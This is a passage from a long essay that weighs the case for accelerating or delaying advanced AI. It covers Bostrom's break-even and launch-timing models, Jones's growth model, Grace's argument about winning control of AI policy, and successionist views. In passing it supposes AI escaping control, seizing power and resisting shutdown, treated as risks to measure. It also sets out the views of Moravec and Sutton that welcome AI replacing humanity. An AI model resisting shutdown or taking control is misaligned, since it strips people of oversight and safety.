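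Those two figures are close, but 0.72 points is nearly a fifth of a 4% risk, whereas 0.6 points is only 3% of a 20% risk. If the risk is 50%, safety researchers could justify a year's delay by removing less than a hundredth of it. If it is below 0.75%, no delay is worthwhile, even one that removes all the risk. On this arithmetic, accelerationists who think the danger is negligible are right to want no delay, and people who think it is large need only modest progress on safety to justify one. Much of their apparent disagreement about values therefore comes from different estimates of p.

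The calculation contains one large value judgement. It is based on a person-affecting view, which counts the interests of people who exist or will exist anyway but gives no weight to creating new people. On this view, extinction is bad because it kills 8.2 billion people, not because it prevents future births.

### Ordinary years, slow cures and old age

The break-even leaves out the value of the year spent waiting, although people would be alive and mostly enjoying it. Including that year makes little difference under Bostrom's assumption that successful AI would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country. That rate is about 1 in 1,400 a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. One ordinary year is a small part of that, so counting it lowers the break-even by only 0.07 percentage points.

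The number of years AI would add matters much more when the choice is between launching now and never launching. If people have 40 years left without AI and 1,400 with it, launching now gives them a longer expected life when (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, so the risk p must be below 97%. If AI would add only 20 years, Bostrom calculates, the limit drops to 33%.

Cures would also take time to arrive. If they always came ten years after the AI, a one-year delay in the AI would still put them off by a year. But a year's delay in the most advanced AI may hold up cures by less than a year, because drug trials take calendar time whoever designs the drug, and biologists would go on using narrower AI tools in the meantime. If cures were held up by only three months, the bar at 4% would fall from 0.72 points to 0.18. Bostrom makes the point about trials when he discusses systems that fall just short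 of general intelligence, yet in his model the death rate falls on the day of launch. An accelerationist can answer that superintelligence would pick drugs that rarely fail and find quicker ways to test them, though nobody knows how much quicker.

Age changes the answer more than any other factor so far. A healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom expects people to have with AI, so that person loses almost nothing by waiting a year. An American in their thirties has about a 0.25% chance of dying in a given year. If the risk from AI is 4%, a year's delay would have to lower it by 0.24 points to be worth it for them. At eighty, the yearly chance of dying is around 5%, and even removing the whole 4% risk wouldn't make up for the wait, so an eighty-year-old who thought only of their own survival would want AI immediately.

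Few eighty-year-olds think only of their own survival. In the discussion under Katja Grace's essay *Winning the power to lose* (2025), David Patterson imagines injecting a friend's six-year-old daughter with a drug that has a 10% chance of killing her and a 50% chance of extending her life to 200. The drug would raise the girl's life expectancy, but her mother would still be furious. Bostrom thinks concern for family roughly cancels out, because people also love their parents and want them to live long enough to be cured. People may have about as many older relatives as younger ones, but most parents would not treat a child's death and a grandparent's death as equal losses.

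### Impatience, and pauses that never end

People usually care less about benefits that are far away. If someone discounts the future by 3% a year, 1,400 years of life are worth only about 33 years today, so the prize shrinks enormously while the danger of dying at launch stays close at hand. Rearranging Bostrom's equations gives a new bar, where d is the discount rate:

m(1 − p) − 1/1,400 − dp

At a 4% risk, that comes to 0.53 points. At 20% it is slightly below zero, so waiting a year is better even if nobody makes any progress on safety.

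But impatience can also favor speed. If life after AI were twice as good as life now, as well as longer, an impatient person would resent every year of waiting, and the bar at a 4% discount rate would rise to about 2.1 points. So an accelerationist who expects material abundance soon after launch can discount the future heavily and still want speed.

| What the person counts | Bar at p = 4% (points) | Bar at p = 20% (points) |
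|---|---|---|
| Survival into the AI era only | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Survival and the ordinary year of waiting | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Survival only, if a year's delay holds up cures by three months | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Survival only, for an American in their thirties | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Survival only, for an eighty-year-old | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| All years of life, discounted at 3% | 0.53 | none |
| The same, if life after AI is twice as good | 2.1 | 1.5 |

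All of this assumes that a one-year delay lasts one year. Even a 1% chance that it becomes permanent would raise the bar at 4% from 0.72 points to about 1.7, because people alive today would never get the cures if the delay were permanent. This calculation quantifies Andreessen's worry about nuclear power, and it gives accelerationists their best reason to reject a delay that otherwise looks worthwhile.

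### How long would Bostrom wait?

Bostrom's paper asks for the best launch date instead of judging one year at a time. In the basic version, people die at a constant rate until launch and at the much lower rate afterwards. The risk of catastrophe starts at some level and falls by a fixed proportion each year as researchers learn more. He then finds the date that gives people alive today the most expected years of life. Some of his results, before any discounting, are:

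| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

A long wait before launch is best when the starting risk is high and researchers reduce it steadily but not quickly. If safety progress is very slow, launching early is usually better because waiting achieves little. The best wait is also short when progress is very fast, because researchers soon finish the useful work.

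Bostrom's model uses a death rate that is hard to defend. To get an average of 40 remaining years from a constant rate, he has to set it at 2.5% a year. That would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times what his own figure of 170,000 a day implies. Real death rates are low for most people and climb steeply in old age, so far fewer people would die during a short delay than his model assumes. With a 20% starting risk that falls by a tenth each year, his formula gives a wait of eight months before launch. With the real death rate of 0.75%, it gives about eleven years, or about nine and a half if the rate is raised to 0.9% to allow for people aging during the wait. At a starting risk of 5%, the formula still gives no wait, so his conclusion that we should launch now holds for people who think the risk is low.

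Later versions of the model add impatience, better lives after AI, and the fact that most people value their next ten years more than ten years in the distant future. (Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it.) These additions change the dates but not the general pattern. The most interesting version distinguishes the time before artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever humans can) from the time after it. Safety researchers have to guess what AGI will be like until it exists, when they can study the real system. Bostrom assumes that the risk then falls quickly at first, at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months and 25% a year for the year after that. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the starting risk is 20%. The best plan in that case, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is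 to build AGI at once if possible and then hold it back for about fifteen months.

Accelerationists would like the first part of this, but the second requires someone to hold back a finished and very valuable system while competitors catch up. Bostrom thinks a company with a clear lead could do this alone, but adds that the leaders are currently only a few months apart. Without such a lead, holding the system back would take a government or an agreement between companies, and accelerationists oppose both. His case for hurrying also depends heavily on his safety assumptions, and is weaker if having the finished system doesn't produce a burst of safety progress.

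Bostrom doesn't call himself an accelerationist, but the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls him one in *Full speed ahead* and describes the position as "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The label fits the first half of Bostrom's slogan better than the second. Bostrom writes that his analysis supports no particular policy by itself, and he lists many ways a badly run pause could backfire, such as pushing research into military programmes or requiring a police apparatus to enforce it.

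### Can one count only the people alive today?

The sharpest replies to Bostrom concern whose interests he counts. He posted a version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. In a comment there, Kulveit objects that Bostrom leaves out most of what existing people want, including good lives for their children and a world that goes on after them. A calculation in years of healthy life omits both wishes, even though the people who have them are alive now. Kulveit also dislikes the comparison with surgery, because a patient decides whether to have an operation, but nobody is going to ask eight billion people whether to launch a superintelligence.

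Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, is harsher. He argues that if earlier generations had reasoned like this, each would have had grounds to stake everything on a slim chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom answers that he was working out what one moral view implies, as philosophers often do, and doesn't endorse it as the whole truth. He adds that governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than about every possible future person. Habryka grants that governments care less about future people, but says this is very different from being indifferent to extinction so long as everyone alive dies happy. He is right that the two attitudes differ, and the model depends on the second.

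Surveys support both men to some extent. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) found that most people, when asked plainly, don't regard human extinction as uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone. Most did when told that the survivors' descendants would have a very good future.

The model also leaves out bad outcomes that don't kill anyone. The commenter cousin_it points out that a small group might make AI obey them and use it to dominate everyone else forever. Someone who fears this more than death should want a higher bar for launching, and a longer life expectancy would make the outcome worse.

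Killing people also differs morally from failing to save them. If AI causes a catastrophe, its developers will have killed people who never agreed to the gamble, whereas people who die of cancer during a delay will have been killed by the disease. Many ethical theories forbid weighing these two kinds of death equally. Accelerationists reply that a law that stops a company from developing a cure is more like stopping a surgeon at gunpoint than like declining to become a surgeon. This reply is fair when the cure is ready and safe, but weaker when the law exists because the cure might kill bystanders.

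Bostrom and his critics agree that the case for haste depends on people dying while they wait, so anything else that keeps them alive weakens it. Better medicine for ageing would weaken it, and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope that later doctors can revive them) might too. When a commenter under Grace's essay suggested cryonics, Barnett said that he cared about billions of people and could not persuade them all to sign up. Still, an accelerationist moved by these deaths has a reason to support research on ageing at least as energetically as AI.

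### Riches are worth less risk than years

Accelerationists who talk about growth face a different calculation. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones imagines an AI that raises living standards by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction in every year that people use it. People can switch it off at any point and keep the wealth they have gained, and Jones asks when they should do so.

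Each extra year brings 10% more consumption and a 1% chance of losing everything, so people should stop when a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption. Jones starts from evidence that Americans value a year of life at about six times their annual consumption. This multiple rises as they get richer, because additional consumption adds less to their lives, while death would still take everything. How fast it rises depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If γ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich, and if γ is 2, it is worth a quarter as much.

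With γ at 1, the multiple is 6 plus the natural logarithm of the factor by which consumption has grown. It reaches 10, and people switch the AI off, when they are about 55 times richer. That takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, the multiple reaches 10 when people are only 57% richer, which takes about four and a half years and carries a risk of about 4%. Many economists think 2 is at least as plausible as 1, so reasonable people could disagree by about 35 years on when to switch off the same AI.

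Jones then lets the AI lengthen lives as well, and the acceptable risk rises sharply even for people who care little about getting richer. If AI doubled the years people had left and did nothing else for them, anyone who just wanted the most expected years would accept any risk below 50%. How much they cared about money wouldn't matter, because both the possible loss and the possible gain would be years of life.

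On Jones's numbers, accelerationists who stress growth, such as Cowen and Andreessen, should be rather cautious unless extra wealth keeps its appeal for people who are already rich. Those who want cures have the stronger case for taking risks.

### What future generations would add

Bostrom once argued almost the opposite of what he argues now. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he observed that the reachable universe could support a vast number of happy lives, and that every second of delay in settling it loses an enormous number of them. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a few decades' delay loses only a tiny fraction of the total, whereas extinction loses all of it. Bostrom concluded that cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. A year's delay would therefore be justified if it cut the risk by a ten-millionth of a point,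 compared with 0.72 points in the person-affecting calculation.

The two papers are compatible. The first counts everyone who might ever live, while the second counts only people who already exist and explicitly leaves the other perspective for future work. Someone unsure which view is right can't just average them, because possible future people are so numerous that they would outweigh present people unless they got almost no weight. Barnett takes this as a reason to reject the sum altogether, arguing that people who do not exist yet are only potential people, and that our choices decide whether they ever exist. Critics find it just as strange that human extinction should matter no more than the deaths of the people alive at the time.

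Even for someone who counts future generations fully, waiting is risky, because civilisation could destroy itself by other means first, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs these dangers against the risk of launching AI. The break-even has the same form as before, except that m is now the yearly chance that something else destroys civilisation. If that chance were 0.1%, a year's delay would have to reduce AI risk by about 0.1 percentage points to break even. Binder was surprised how easily a launch risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also noticed that people who care only about their own survival would accept larger gambles. Giving them better safety techniques could tempt them to launch earlier, and might not make humanity safer overall.

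Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell make a more ambitious argument for speed in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They suppose that some stages of technology, such as the age of nuclear weapons, are dangerous to live in. If a stage carries a 0.5% risk each year and lasts twenty years, the total risk is about 9.5%. Getting through it in ten years cuts that to about 4.9%. Faster growth also makes people richer, and richer people give up more consumption for safety. Risk may therefore rise and then fall as technology advances, and acceleration may bring the safe period closer even if it makes the next few years more dangerous.

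The argument works well for dangers that build up over time, but is less convincing when the danger comes from a particular step, such as switching on a new system. If that system has a 10% chance of escaping human control when developers switch it on, doing so sooner doesn't shorten anyone's exposure and may leave less time to make it safe. Aschenbrenner and Trammell recognise this distinction. Their more optimistic result also depends on governments choosing sensible safety policies as people grow richer, so accelerationists who oppose such policies can't rely on it.

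Ord, an Oxford philosopher, argues that faster progress doesn't necessarily benefit humanity in the long run. He uses a graph of how well humanity is doing over its whole history, where the area under the curve is the total value. Advancing progress by a year slides the future part of the curve a year to the left. If humanity ends at a fixed date, say because of an astronomical event, people gain an extra year at the most advanced stage, which could be worth a great deal. But if the end comes from a technology that people invent at a certain stage, it also comes a year sooner. Humanity then goes through the same later stages but loses a year of roughly today's quality.

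Ord concludes in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) that we know too little about how humanity will end to say whether general acceleration is good for it. He would rather speed up some kinds of progress relative to others. An accelerationist who cares about existing people can dismiss this concern, since those people gain from cures that come in their lifetimes whenever humanity ends. It is harder for Verdon to dismiss, because he justifies speed by the growth of civilisation over cosmic time.

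### What a few people would actually accept

Several people gave figures in the comments under Grace's essay. Logan Riggs started from the same idea as the break-even. He rounded the yearly death rate up to 1% and said a year's delay was worth it only if it cut the risk by a full percentage point. Michael Dickens replied that this held only for someone who didn't care about people not yet born. Riggs agreed that valuing them would lower the figure drastically.

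Barnett put the chance that AI would directly cause human extinction within thirty years at about 4%. He mostly judges policies by how they affect people alive now or soon to be born, and he is less worried than most people about AI successors. He thought that, by ordinary moral standards, a year of delay would have to cut the risk by closer to 1 percentage point than 0.1 to be worthwhile. As evidence, he pointed to how much people spend on health and how little they spend on preventing extinction, and to government debt, low savings and falling birth rates, none of which suggests much concern for the distant future.

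Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, would accept a year's delay, all things considered, if it cut existential risk by 0.1 percentage points. Most of that figure accounts for the danger that an outside shock during the delay would leave AI in worse hands. If the only harm from waiting were the deaths of people who died that year, he would accept a cut of just 0.002 points. About 0.7% of people die each year, so he gives their deaths several hundred times less weight than the bare break-even does. He does so because he cares mainly about the long run, not because he thinks those deaths are unimportant.

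Habryka first read the 0.1 percentage points as a direct trade of extinction risk for a year of AI's benefits, and thought it far too high. He said no government would knowingly accept a 0.1% chance of extinction to get AGI a year earlier, and guessed that society would accept about 0.01%. Greenblatt was less sure, because governments seem to tolerate a large risk of nuclear war that they could reduce by making some sacrifices.

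Behaviour is weak evidence for any of these figures. Greenblatt noted that people also spend very little on research into ageing, which by Barnett's method would imply that they don't much mind dying of old age. Barnett answered that campaigns against smoking and efforts to limit the harm from air pollution and obesity do slow the damage of ageing, even if people don't describe them that way. Greenblatt partly accepted this. We can't infer from spending on hospitals or neglect of nuclear risk what people would choose if somebody described the AI gamble to them clearly.

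Barnett and Greenblatt might still agree about a particular pause, despite the gap between 1 point and 0.002. Greenblatt thinks that a well-timed two-year pause, at about the point when AI can do all the work relevant to safety itself, would cut the risk of AI seizing power by around a half, or perhaps a third. A two-year pause has to reduce the risk by about 1.5 points to make up for the people who die in the meantime. Halving Barnett's 4% risk would reduce it by 2 points, so the pause would be worthwhile even with no weight on future generations. Cutting it by a third would fall just short. Barnett rejects the pause mainly because he doubts that it would reduce the risk much, since he thinks researchers make AI safer by developing it and putting it to use.

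## How could winning control of AI policy be a loss for the winner?

Barnett and Greenblatt want different policies largely because they expect a pause to have different effects. At least one of them is mistaken, and if that person gets his way, his policy will damage what he cares about. Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, wrote *Winning the power to lose* about this possibility.

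Grace cites Kevin Roose's verdict that accelerationists won when Altman returned to OpenAI. She leaves open whether he was right, but says they would have won in the way a dog wins when it escapes from its owner onto a road. The dog got what it wanted against its owner's wishes. But if it enjoys being alive, whether it is better off depends on how dangerous the road is, and escaping did nothing to change that.

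Her other two examples involve cars. Two people fighting over a steering wheel may both want to get home and disagree only about which way is safe. Whoever wins the wheel, they will crash or arrive together. And when Grace was about twelve, her little brother kept taking off his seatbelt on the drive back from a family holiday, and she kept putting it back on. It happened to be on when a van hit the car. He had lost the fight, but he stayed in his seat and grew up healthy. "The real game is played against reality," Grace writes. Winning control of AI policy is like winning the wheel, which doesn't ensure that anyone gets home safely.

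Grace's examples favour the cautious side a little. Everyone knows that roads are dangerous for dogs, and a seatbelt only makes a child less comfortable, whereas slowing AI may lead to deaths. Her reasoning applies equally well to an example that an accelerationist could choose. An ambulance passenger who thinks the bridge ahead has collapsed grabs the wheel and takes the long way round. If the bridge is fine, the patient dies needlessly, and the patient may be the passenger's own mother.

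### Do the two sides disagree about facts?

The argument works only if both sides want roughly the same things, such as long lives and a good future, and will share the result whoever wins. Their disagreement must then be about what AI will do. Grace says most contests for power aren't like this, because one side usually gains what the other loses.

Some evidence suggests that the quarrel over AI is mostly factual. *Why They Disagree* (2025) used an algorithm to map the arguments that prominent supporters and critics of AI made on the Lex Fridman podcast. The two sides disagreed mainly about cause and effect and what will happen, and much less about morals. The paper acknowledges that the arguments people make on a podcast aren't always the reasons they hold their views. A guest who expects to get rich from AI, for example, is unlikely to give that as a reason.

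The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a debate among 22 forecasters and specialists in the spring of 2023. The worried group gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, the sceptics gave 0.12%, and neither group persuaded the other much. When estimates differ by more than a hundredfold, people with identical values could easily want opposite policies.

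Grace's argument applies to accelerationists who want to be alive and well in thirty years and think fast AI is the way to achieve that. Some accelerationists want a different future from their opponents, and the argument doesn't apply to them.

### What each mistake costs

Suppose both sides score the results in the same way. A great future with fast AI is worth 100, and a catastrophe is worth 0. Going slowly is safe but delays the benefits, so it is worth 95. (Someone who cared only about living to see the AI era, and who faced the world's average death rate, would give that score to a safe delay of almost seven years.) If p is the chance that going fast ends in catastrophe, going fast is worth 100 × (1 − p) on average, which is more than 95 only when p is below 5%.

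If accelerationists win control when the true risk is 20%, they go fast and get a future worth 80 on average. They would have gotten 95 if they had lost. If the true risk is 2%, going fast is worth 98, so a victory for the cautious side leaves everyone 3 points worse off, including the people who campaigned for it.

Grace argues that whichever side is further from the truth about AI risk harms itself by winning, and she says that abandoning AI over no real risk would be a loss for the worried as well. Her argument does not by itself favor caution, because it doesn't show that a 20% risk is more likely than a 2% risk. She does think the danger is large enough to call for care, and she jokes that accelerationists have not won control, "which in my opinion improves their chances of winning the future". But she needs separate evidence that the danger is that large. An accelerationist can accept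 every step of her argument and conclude that the cautious side would harm itself by winning.

The example favours caution because wrongly going fast can lose up to 95 points, while wrongly going slowly can lose no more than 5. Someone who can't tell whether the risk is 2% or 20% should go slowly if there is more than a one-in-six chance that it is 20%. An accelerationist therefore needs to be quite confident of being right, not just more likely right than wrong, before a policy win is good news.

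That conclusion depends heavily on the 95, which accelerationists have good reason to dispute. If the slowdown became permanent, it might be worth only 70, and speed would be better at any risk below 30%. The example also assumes that going slowly removes all the danger, whereas Barnett thinks a pause would remove very little. If it cut the risk by only a tenth, caution would be worth 95 × (1 − 0.9p), and speed would be better at any risk below about 34%. At a 20% risk, accelerationists would get 80 if they won and about 78 if they lost.

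### A private prize

The commenter YonatanK thought Grace had made an obvious point about politics and missed what was unusual about AI. Voters already argue over who would keep the country safe, and they all live with the result. YonatanK was frustrated that Grace treated everyone as sharing the same fate, when some accelerationists might try to "run away with the whole game".

YonatanK is right about elections, since a voter who backs a disastrous war suffers from it along with everyone else. This makes Grace's point less original but still true. Voters who choose badly can also usually try again a few years later, which would be impossible after extinction.

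The complaint about running away with the game is more serious, because it attacks the premise that everyone shares the result. The example can include it. Let b be an extra prize that the winner collects if fast development succeeds, such as a fortune or a position of great power. Speed now pays the winner when

(1 − p) × (100 + b) > 95

At a 20% risk, b has to be more than 18.75. The next table gives the figure for other risks.

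| True risk of going fast | Value of speed to everyone else | Value of caution | Prize the winner needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98 | 95 | none |
| 5% | 95 | 95 | anything above 0 |
| 10% | 90 | 95 | more than 5.6 |
| 20% | 80 | 95 | more than 18.75 |
| 50% | 50 | 95 | more than 90 |
| 90% | 10 | 95 | more than 850 |

The figures rise steeply because the winner must survive to benefit from winning. Someone who hopes to own the future still needs the AI to obey, so they share everyone else's interest in whether it will.

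A prize of 18.75 would add nearly a fifth to the value of a great future. A founder who already expected centuries of healthy life in a rich world would have to care that much about being the richest person in it, or about ruling it. Money alone may not be enough, because an extra dollar matters less to people who have plenty, as in Jones's model, but power might be. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that no company today earns even 1% of the world's income, and warns that AI could concentrate power far more than anything has so far.

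Status may matter more than either. Another commenter under Grace's essay, george_adams, pointed out that people will risk death for it, citing Japan's kamikaze pilots. On this account, the creators of advanced AI gain status until the moment of ruin. That would change the calculation, because a reward that arrives before the launch doesn't depend on the launch going well. At a 20% risk, an early reward has to be worth only 15 points, compared with 18.75 for a later one. At a 90% risk, the figures are 85 and 850. Executives who become rich and famous during the race could therefore come out ahead by their own reckoning, even if they thought the danger very high.

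The objection may therefore succeed for a few founders and investors, but it hardly applies to anyone else who wants AI sooner. With a prize of 50 and a risk of 20%, a founder expects 120 from speed and 95 from caution, while the engineers and patients who helped the founder win expect 80 from speed and 95 from caution. Grace's argument still holds for them, and they have another reason to ask what their leaders expect to gain.

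Accelerationists can make the same objection to supporters of a slowdown. A company might support a licensing law because it would shut out competitors, as Andreessen suspects of the people he calls bootleggers. If the true risk is 2%, that company needs a private gain of only 3 points to prefer the slowdown. This is less than it would need to prefer mistaken acceleration, because on these numbers a mistaken slowdown does less harm.

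All of this assumes that the prize is extra and that nobody else loses by it. A few weeks after Grace's essay appeared on LessWrong, YonatanK (2025), in *$500 bounty for engagement on asymmetric AI risk*, offered money to anyone who would take seriously the danger that a small group with obedient AI would turn on everybody else. Mitchell Porter replied that today's leaders would be more likely to disarm their rivals than to exterminate them. He also doubted that they would rule for long, because the AI would do nearly all the thinking behind their decisions. Seth Herd thought that a group that wiped out most of humanity would probably rebuild a civilisation with more joy than suffering, though this would be no comfort to him or anyone he knew.

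A takeover could spoil the shared result without killing anyone. If it left everyone outside the group with a life worth 60, they would be better off with caution, even if the AI were certain to do what its owners intended. One side's gain would then be the other's loss, as in an ordinary contest.

### The two doctors

One reader told Grace that her essay reminded them of *The Epistemic Prisoner's Dilemma*, which a user called MBlume posted on the same forum in 2009. It describes a prisoner's dilemma in which nobody is selfish. In the ordinary version, each of two people does better by being selfish, whatever the other does, but if both are selfish, they end up worse off than if both had cooperated.

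Two doctors are fighting an epidemic in a village. One is more than 99% sure that the disease is malaria, and the other is equally sure that it is bird flu. Each is offered a choice in a separate room. The malaria doctor can take 5,000 doses of malaria medicine or 10,000 of bird-flu medicine. The bird-flu doctor can take 5,000 doses of bird-flu medicine or 10,000 of malaria medicine. Each thinks the larger pile is useless and takes the smaller one, so the village gets 5,000 doses that work. If both had taken the larger pile, the village would have got 10,000 working doses whichever disease it had.

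Somebody has to lose the fight over the one steering wheel in Grace's car, but the doctors can trade because each controls something. AI politics often looks more like the village than the car. A cautious senator may not much mind how quickly companies can build power stations, and so could support faster construction, which matters a lot to accelerationists. In return, accelerationists who think shutdown drills for AI models are a harmless waste of money could vote to fund them. Each side would get something it values and give up little it cares about. In *Failing the Future*, Leicht argues for more cooperation of this kind and warns people who worry about safety not to assume that a rival's defeat is a victory for them.

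Good intentions don't guarantee that people will keep such a bargain. One reader of MBlume's post proposed to talk the other doctor into taking the 10,000 malaria doses and then break the agreement by taking the remaining 5,000, since that would save the most lives. The same reader would cooperate if the choice came up three times, because cooperating throughout would yield 30,000 doses, while cheating once and losing the colleague's trust would yield 25,000. Political opponents usually deal with each other repeatedly, but someone who believes that this year's law will decide whether humanity survives, or whether it ever gets advanced AI, may see no reason to preserve trust for later.

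The philosopher Kevin Zollman describes a similar trap in conversation in *The theory of games as a tool for the social epistemologist* (2019). In his example, Ann gives a 10% chance that a novelist will finish a series and Bob gives 75%. Each wants both of them to have accurate beliefs. If they measure accuracy by squaring the error, as forecasters often do, each will judge that meeting in the middle would halve the harm from their disagreement. But each will also judge it even better to stay put while the other moves, so neither moves, even though neither has bad motives.

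### Why they don't just agree

The mathematician Robert Aumann showed that perfectly rational people can't go on disagreeing if they start from the same assumptions and know each other's conclusions and rationality. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* repeats a common doubt about applying this to real disputes, because people rarely start from the same assumptions.

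The curse in that title affects people who can act alone. Suppose ten laboratories could each launch a risky system, and each makes an honest estimate of whether launching would do good. The laboratory that goes ahead will probably be the one that overestimates the most. A sensible laboratory would therefore lower its own estimate before acting on it, as a careful bidder at an auction allows for the chance that the winning bid overvalues the goods. Accelerationists can make the same point about vetoes, because if any one of ten regulators could block a system, the most pessimistic would decide for everyone.

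Whether a compromise favors caution or speed can depend on how it is calculated. The plain average of the Forecasting Research Institute's two figures, 20% and 0.12%, is about 10%, which is double the 5% break-even and so favors caution. Some forecasters prefer to average the odds by multiplying them together and taking the square root, which gives about 1.7% and favors speed. Two groups that had agreed to compromise could therefore have the same quarrel again over which method to use.

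A single figure for the risk may also overstate how much anyone knows. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a paper from CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, describes a die with a star on one face, no star on two others, and three faces that nobody has seen. The chance of rolling a star is somewhere between one in six and four in six, and calculation can't narrow that range until someone looks at the hidden faces. CSET thinks AI risk is mostly like this, a matter of ignorance more than chance. If all anyone can say is that the risk lies somewhere between 2% and 20%, the break-even point is inside that range, and the calculation doesn't settle what to do.

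### Finding out who is right

Learning the true risk before choosing how fast to go is valuable. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 2% or 20%. Going fast is then worth 89 on average and going slowly 95, while learning the risk first and then choosing is worth 96.5. That knowledge is therefore worth 7.5 points to accelerationists who have won and are about to press ahead, and 1.5 to cautious winners who are about to slow things down. Both should want to fund research on the risk, but on these numbers the accelerationists should want it more.

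But the research has to be good enough to change someone's mind. If a test of AI safety gives the right answer four times in five, a reassuring result leaves a one-in-five chance that the risk is really 20%. That chance is above the one-in-six threshold, so a sensible person would go slowly whatever the test showed, and running it would be pointless. A reassuring result from a test that is right nine times in ten would justify going fast. Accelerationists who complain that no evidence would satisfy their opponents should ask for better tests, and they can fairly ask in advance what result would be enough.

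A bet can show whether people mean what they say, but nobody could collect on a bet after extinction. The optimist therefore usually pays first. For example, an accelerationist who thinks the risk over the next ten years is 2% could give $100 to a worried friend who thinks it is 20%, and the friend would promise to pay back more if the world is still here then. Ignoring interest, the accelerationist gains on average from any repayment above about $102, and the friend gains from any below $125. If they settled on $110, that would prove both are sincere, but nobody would learn who was right until the ten years were up. Bets on earlier signs are more useful, such as how often next year's models will ignore an instruction to shut down.

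Both sides could use those same signs to agree in advance on what would change their positions. An accelerationist might agree to accept a limit if independent testers found that models regularly resisted being switched off, and a campaigner for licensing might agree to drop that demand if several generations of more capable models passed the same tests. Agreement will be much harder once the results are in, because whoever dislikes them will find fault with the test, and may be right.

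When neither side can prove its case, reversible steps are worth more than irreversible ones. At the death rate that makes a seven-year delay worth 95, waiting one year lowers the value by about three-quarters of a point. If people learned during that year whether the risk was 2% or 20%, waiting and then choosing would be worth about 96, which is better than committing now to either policy. Reversibility also matters in how companies release their systems, because a company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers but not one whose files it has published for anyone to download.

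## Do accelerationists want the same future as their opponents?

Katja Grace's argument assumes that both sides would regret an AI catastrophe. Commenting on her essay, Barnett agreed that most people want a good future and want to avoid disaster, but added that his disagreements with the cautious side are often about values as well as facts. If some accelerationists wouldn't regret a catastrophe, they could win and cause one without losing anything by their own standards.

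### Taking even odds

Adam Kaufman, another commenter, wrote that some people would happily accept a 50% chance of death in exchange for a 50% chance of an aligned superintelligence. Others would refuse a 10% chance of extinction even if the other 90% were utopia. People who differ in this way could agree on every fact about AI and still want opposite policies.

Logan Riggs replied that Kaufman had left out what happens to people who refuse the gamble. Someone who will certainly die of an illness next year should take even odds, but most people who refuse would get an ordinary life, probably for decades, and may get a better offer later. Suppose someone with a 1% chance of dying each year would gladly take even odds today. If waiting two years cut the gamble's risk to 40%, waiting would raise their chance of seeing the AI era from 50% to about 59%, so even this willing gambler would do better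 to wait.

The selfish reason to speed up AI has also weakened, as Knight Lee pointed out in the same discussion. When superintelligence seemed a century away, most adults could expect to die before it arrived unless somebody sped it up. If it is ten years away, most adults alive today will live to see it even if it is delayed by several years.

People's instincts don't always favor the option with the most expected years of life, though. Yair Halberstadt asked Riggs whether he would flip a switch with a 90% chance of killing everyone and a 10% chance of making them immortal. Flipping it looks better by that measure, but Riggs's gut reaction was "nope!" He may value his next ten years far more than ten years in the distant future, or he may not want to gamble with other people's lives.

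Consent is also an issue in David Patterson's story about the friend's daughter and the drug that might kill her or greatly extend her life, because nobody asked the girl or her mother. Another commenter, philh, compared the story to early smallpox inoculation, and that history somewhat helps the accelerationists. In Boston's epidemic of 1721, about one in fifty of the people doctors deliberately infected died, compared with about one in seven of those who caught smallpox naturally. Benjamin Franklin bitterly regretted not having his four-year-old son inoculated after the boy died of smallpox in 1736. So a parent can reasonably accept some risk of killing a child to avoid a greater risk of the child dying, and accelerationists can argue that ageing will kill everyone who isn't treated.

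But each family made its own decision about inoculation. Those who distrusted it could refuse, or wait to see what happened to the first few hundred patients. Launching a superintelligence would commit everyone at once. An accelerationist can fairly answer that a ban also binds everyone, including a dying patient who would have taken the gamble, so neither policy has unanimous consent. But under a temporary ban, most people would live long enough to reconsider.

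Grace's argument still applies to risk-tolerant accelerationists. If they take even odds and the AI kills them, they lose what they were gambling for. They differ from cautious people in how much they would give up to improve the odds, so they still need to know what the odds are.

### The children of our minds

Successionists, who would accept or welcome being replaced, are a harder case. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the view its most appealing form in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He saw intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, inheriting its culture instead of its genes. People would live off the machines' work for a while, but eventually the machines would "seek their own fortunes while we, their aged parents, silently fade away". Moravec didn't think much would be lost, because he expected the machines to remember almost everything about us,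 perhaps even how individual minds worked.

Richard Sutton quoted Moravec in his 2023 talk "AI Succession", including the advice to "bow out when we can no longer contribute". He asked why anyone would want to keep greater beings subservient. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he explained why he considers succession inevitable:

1. No government or organisation acts for humanity as a whole.
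2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
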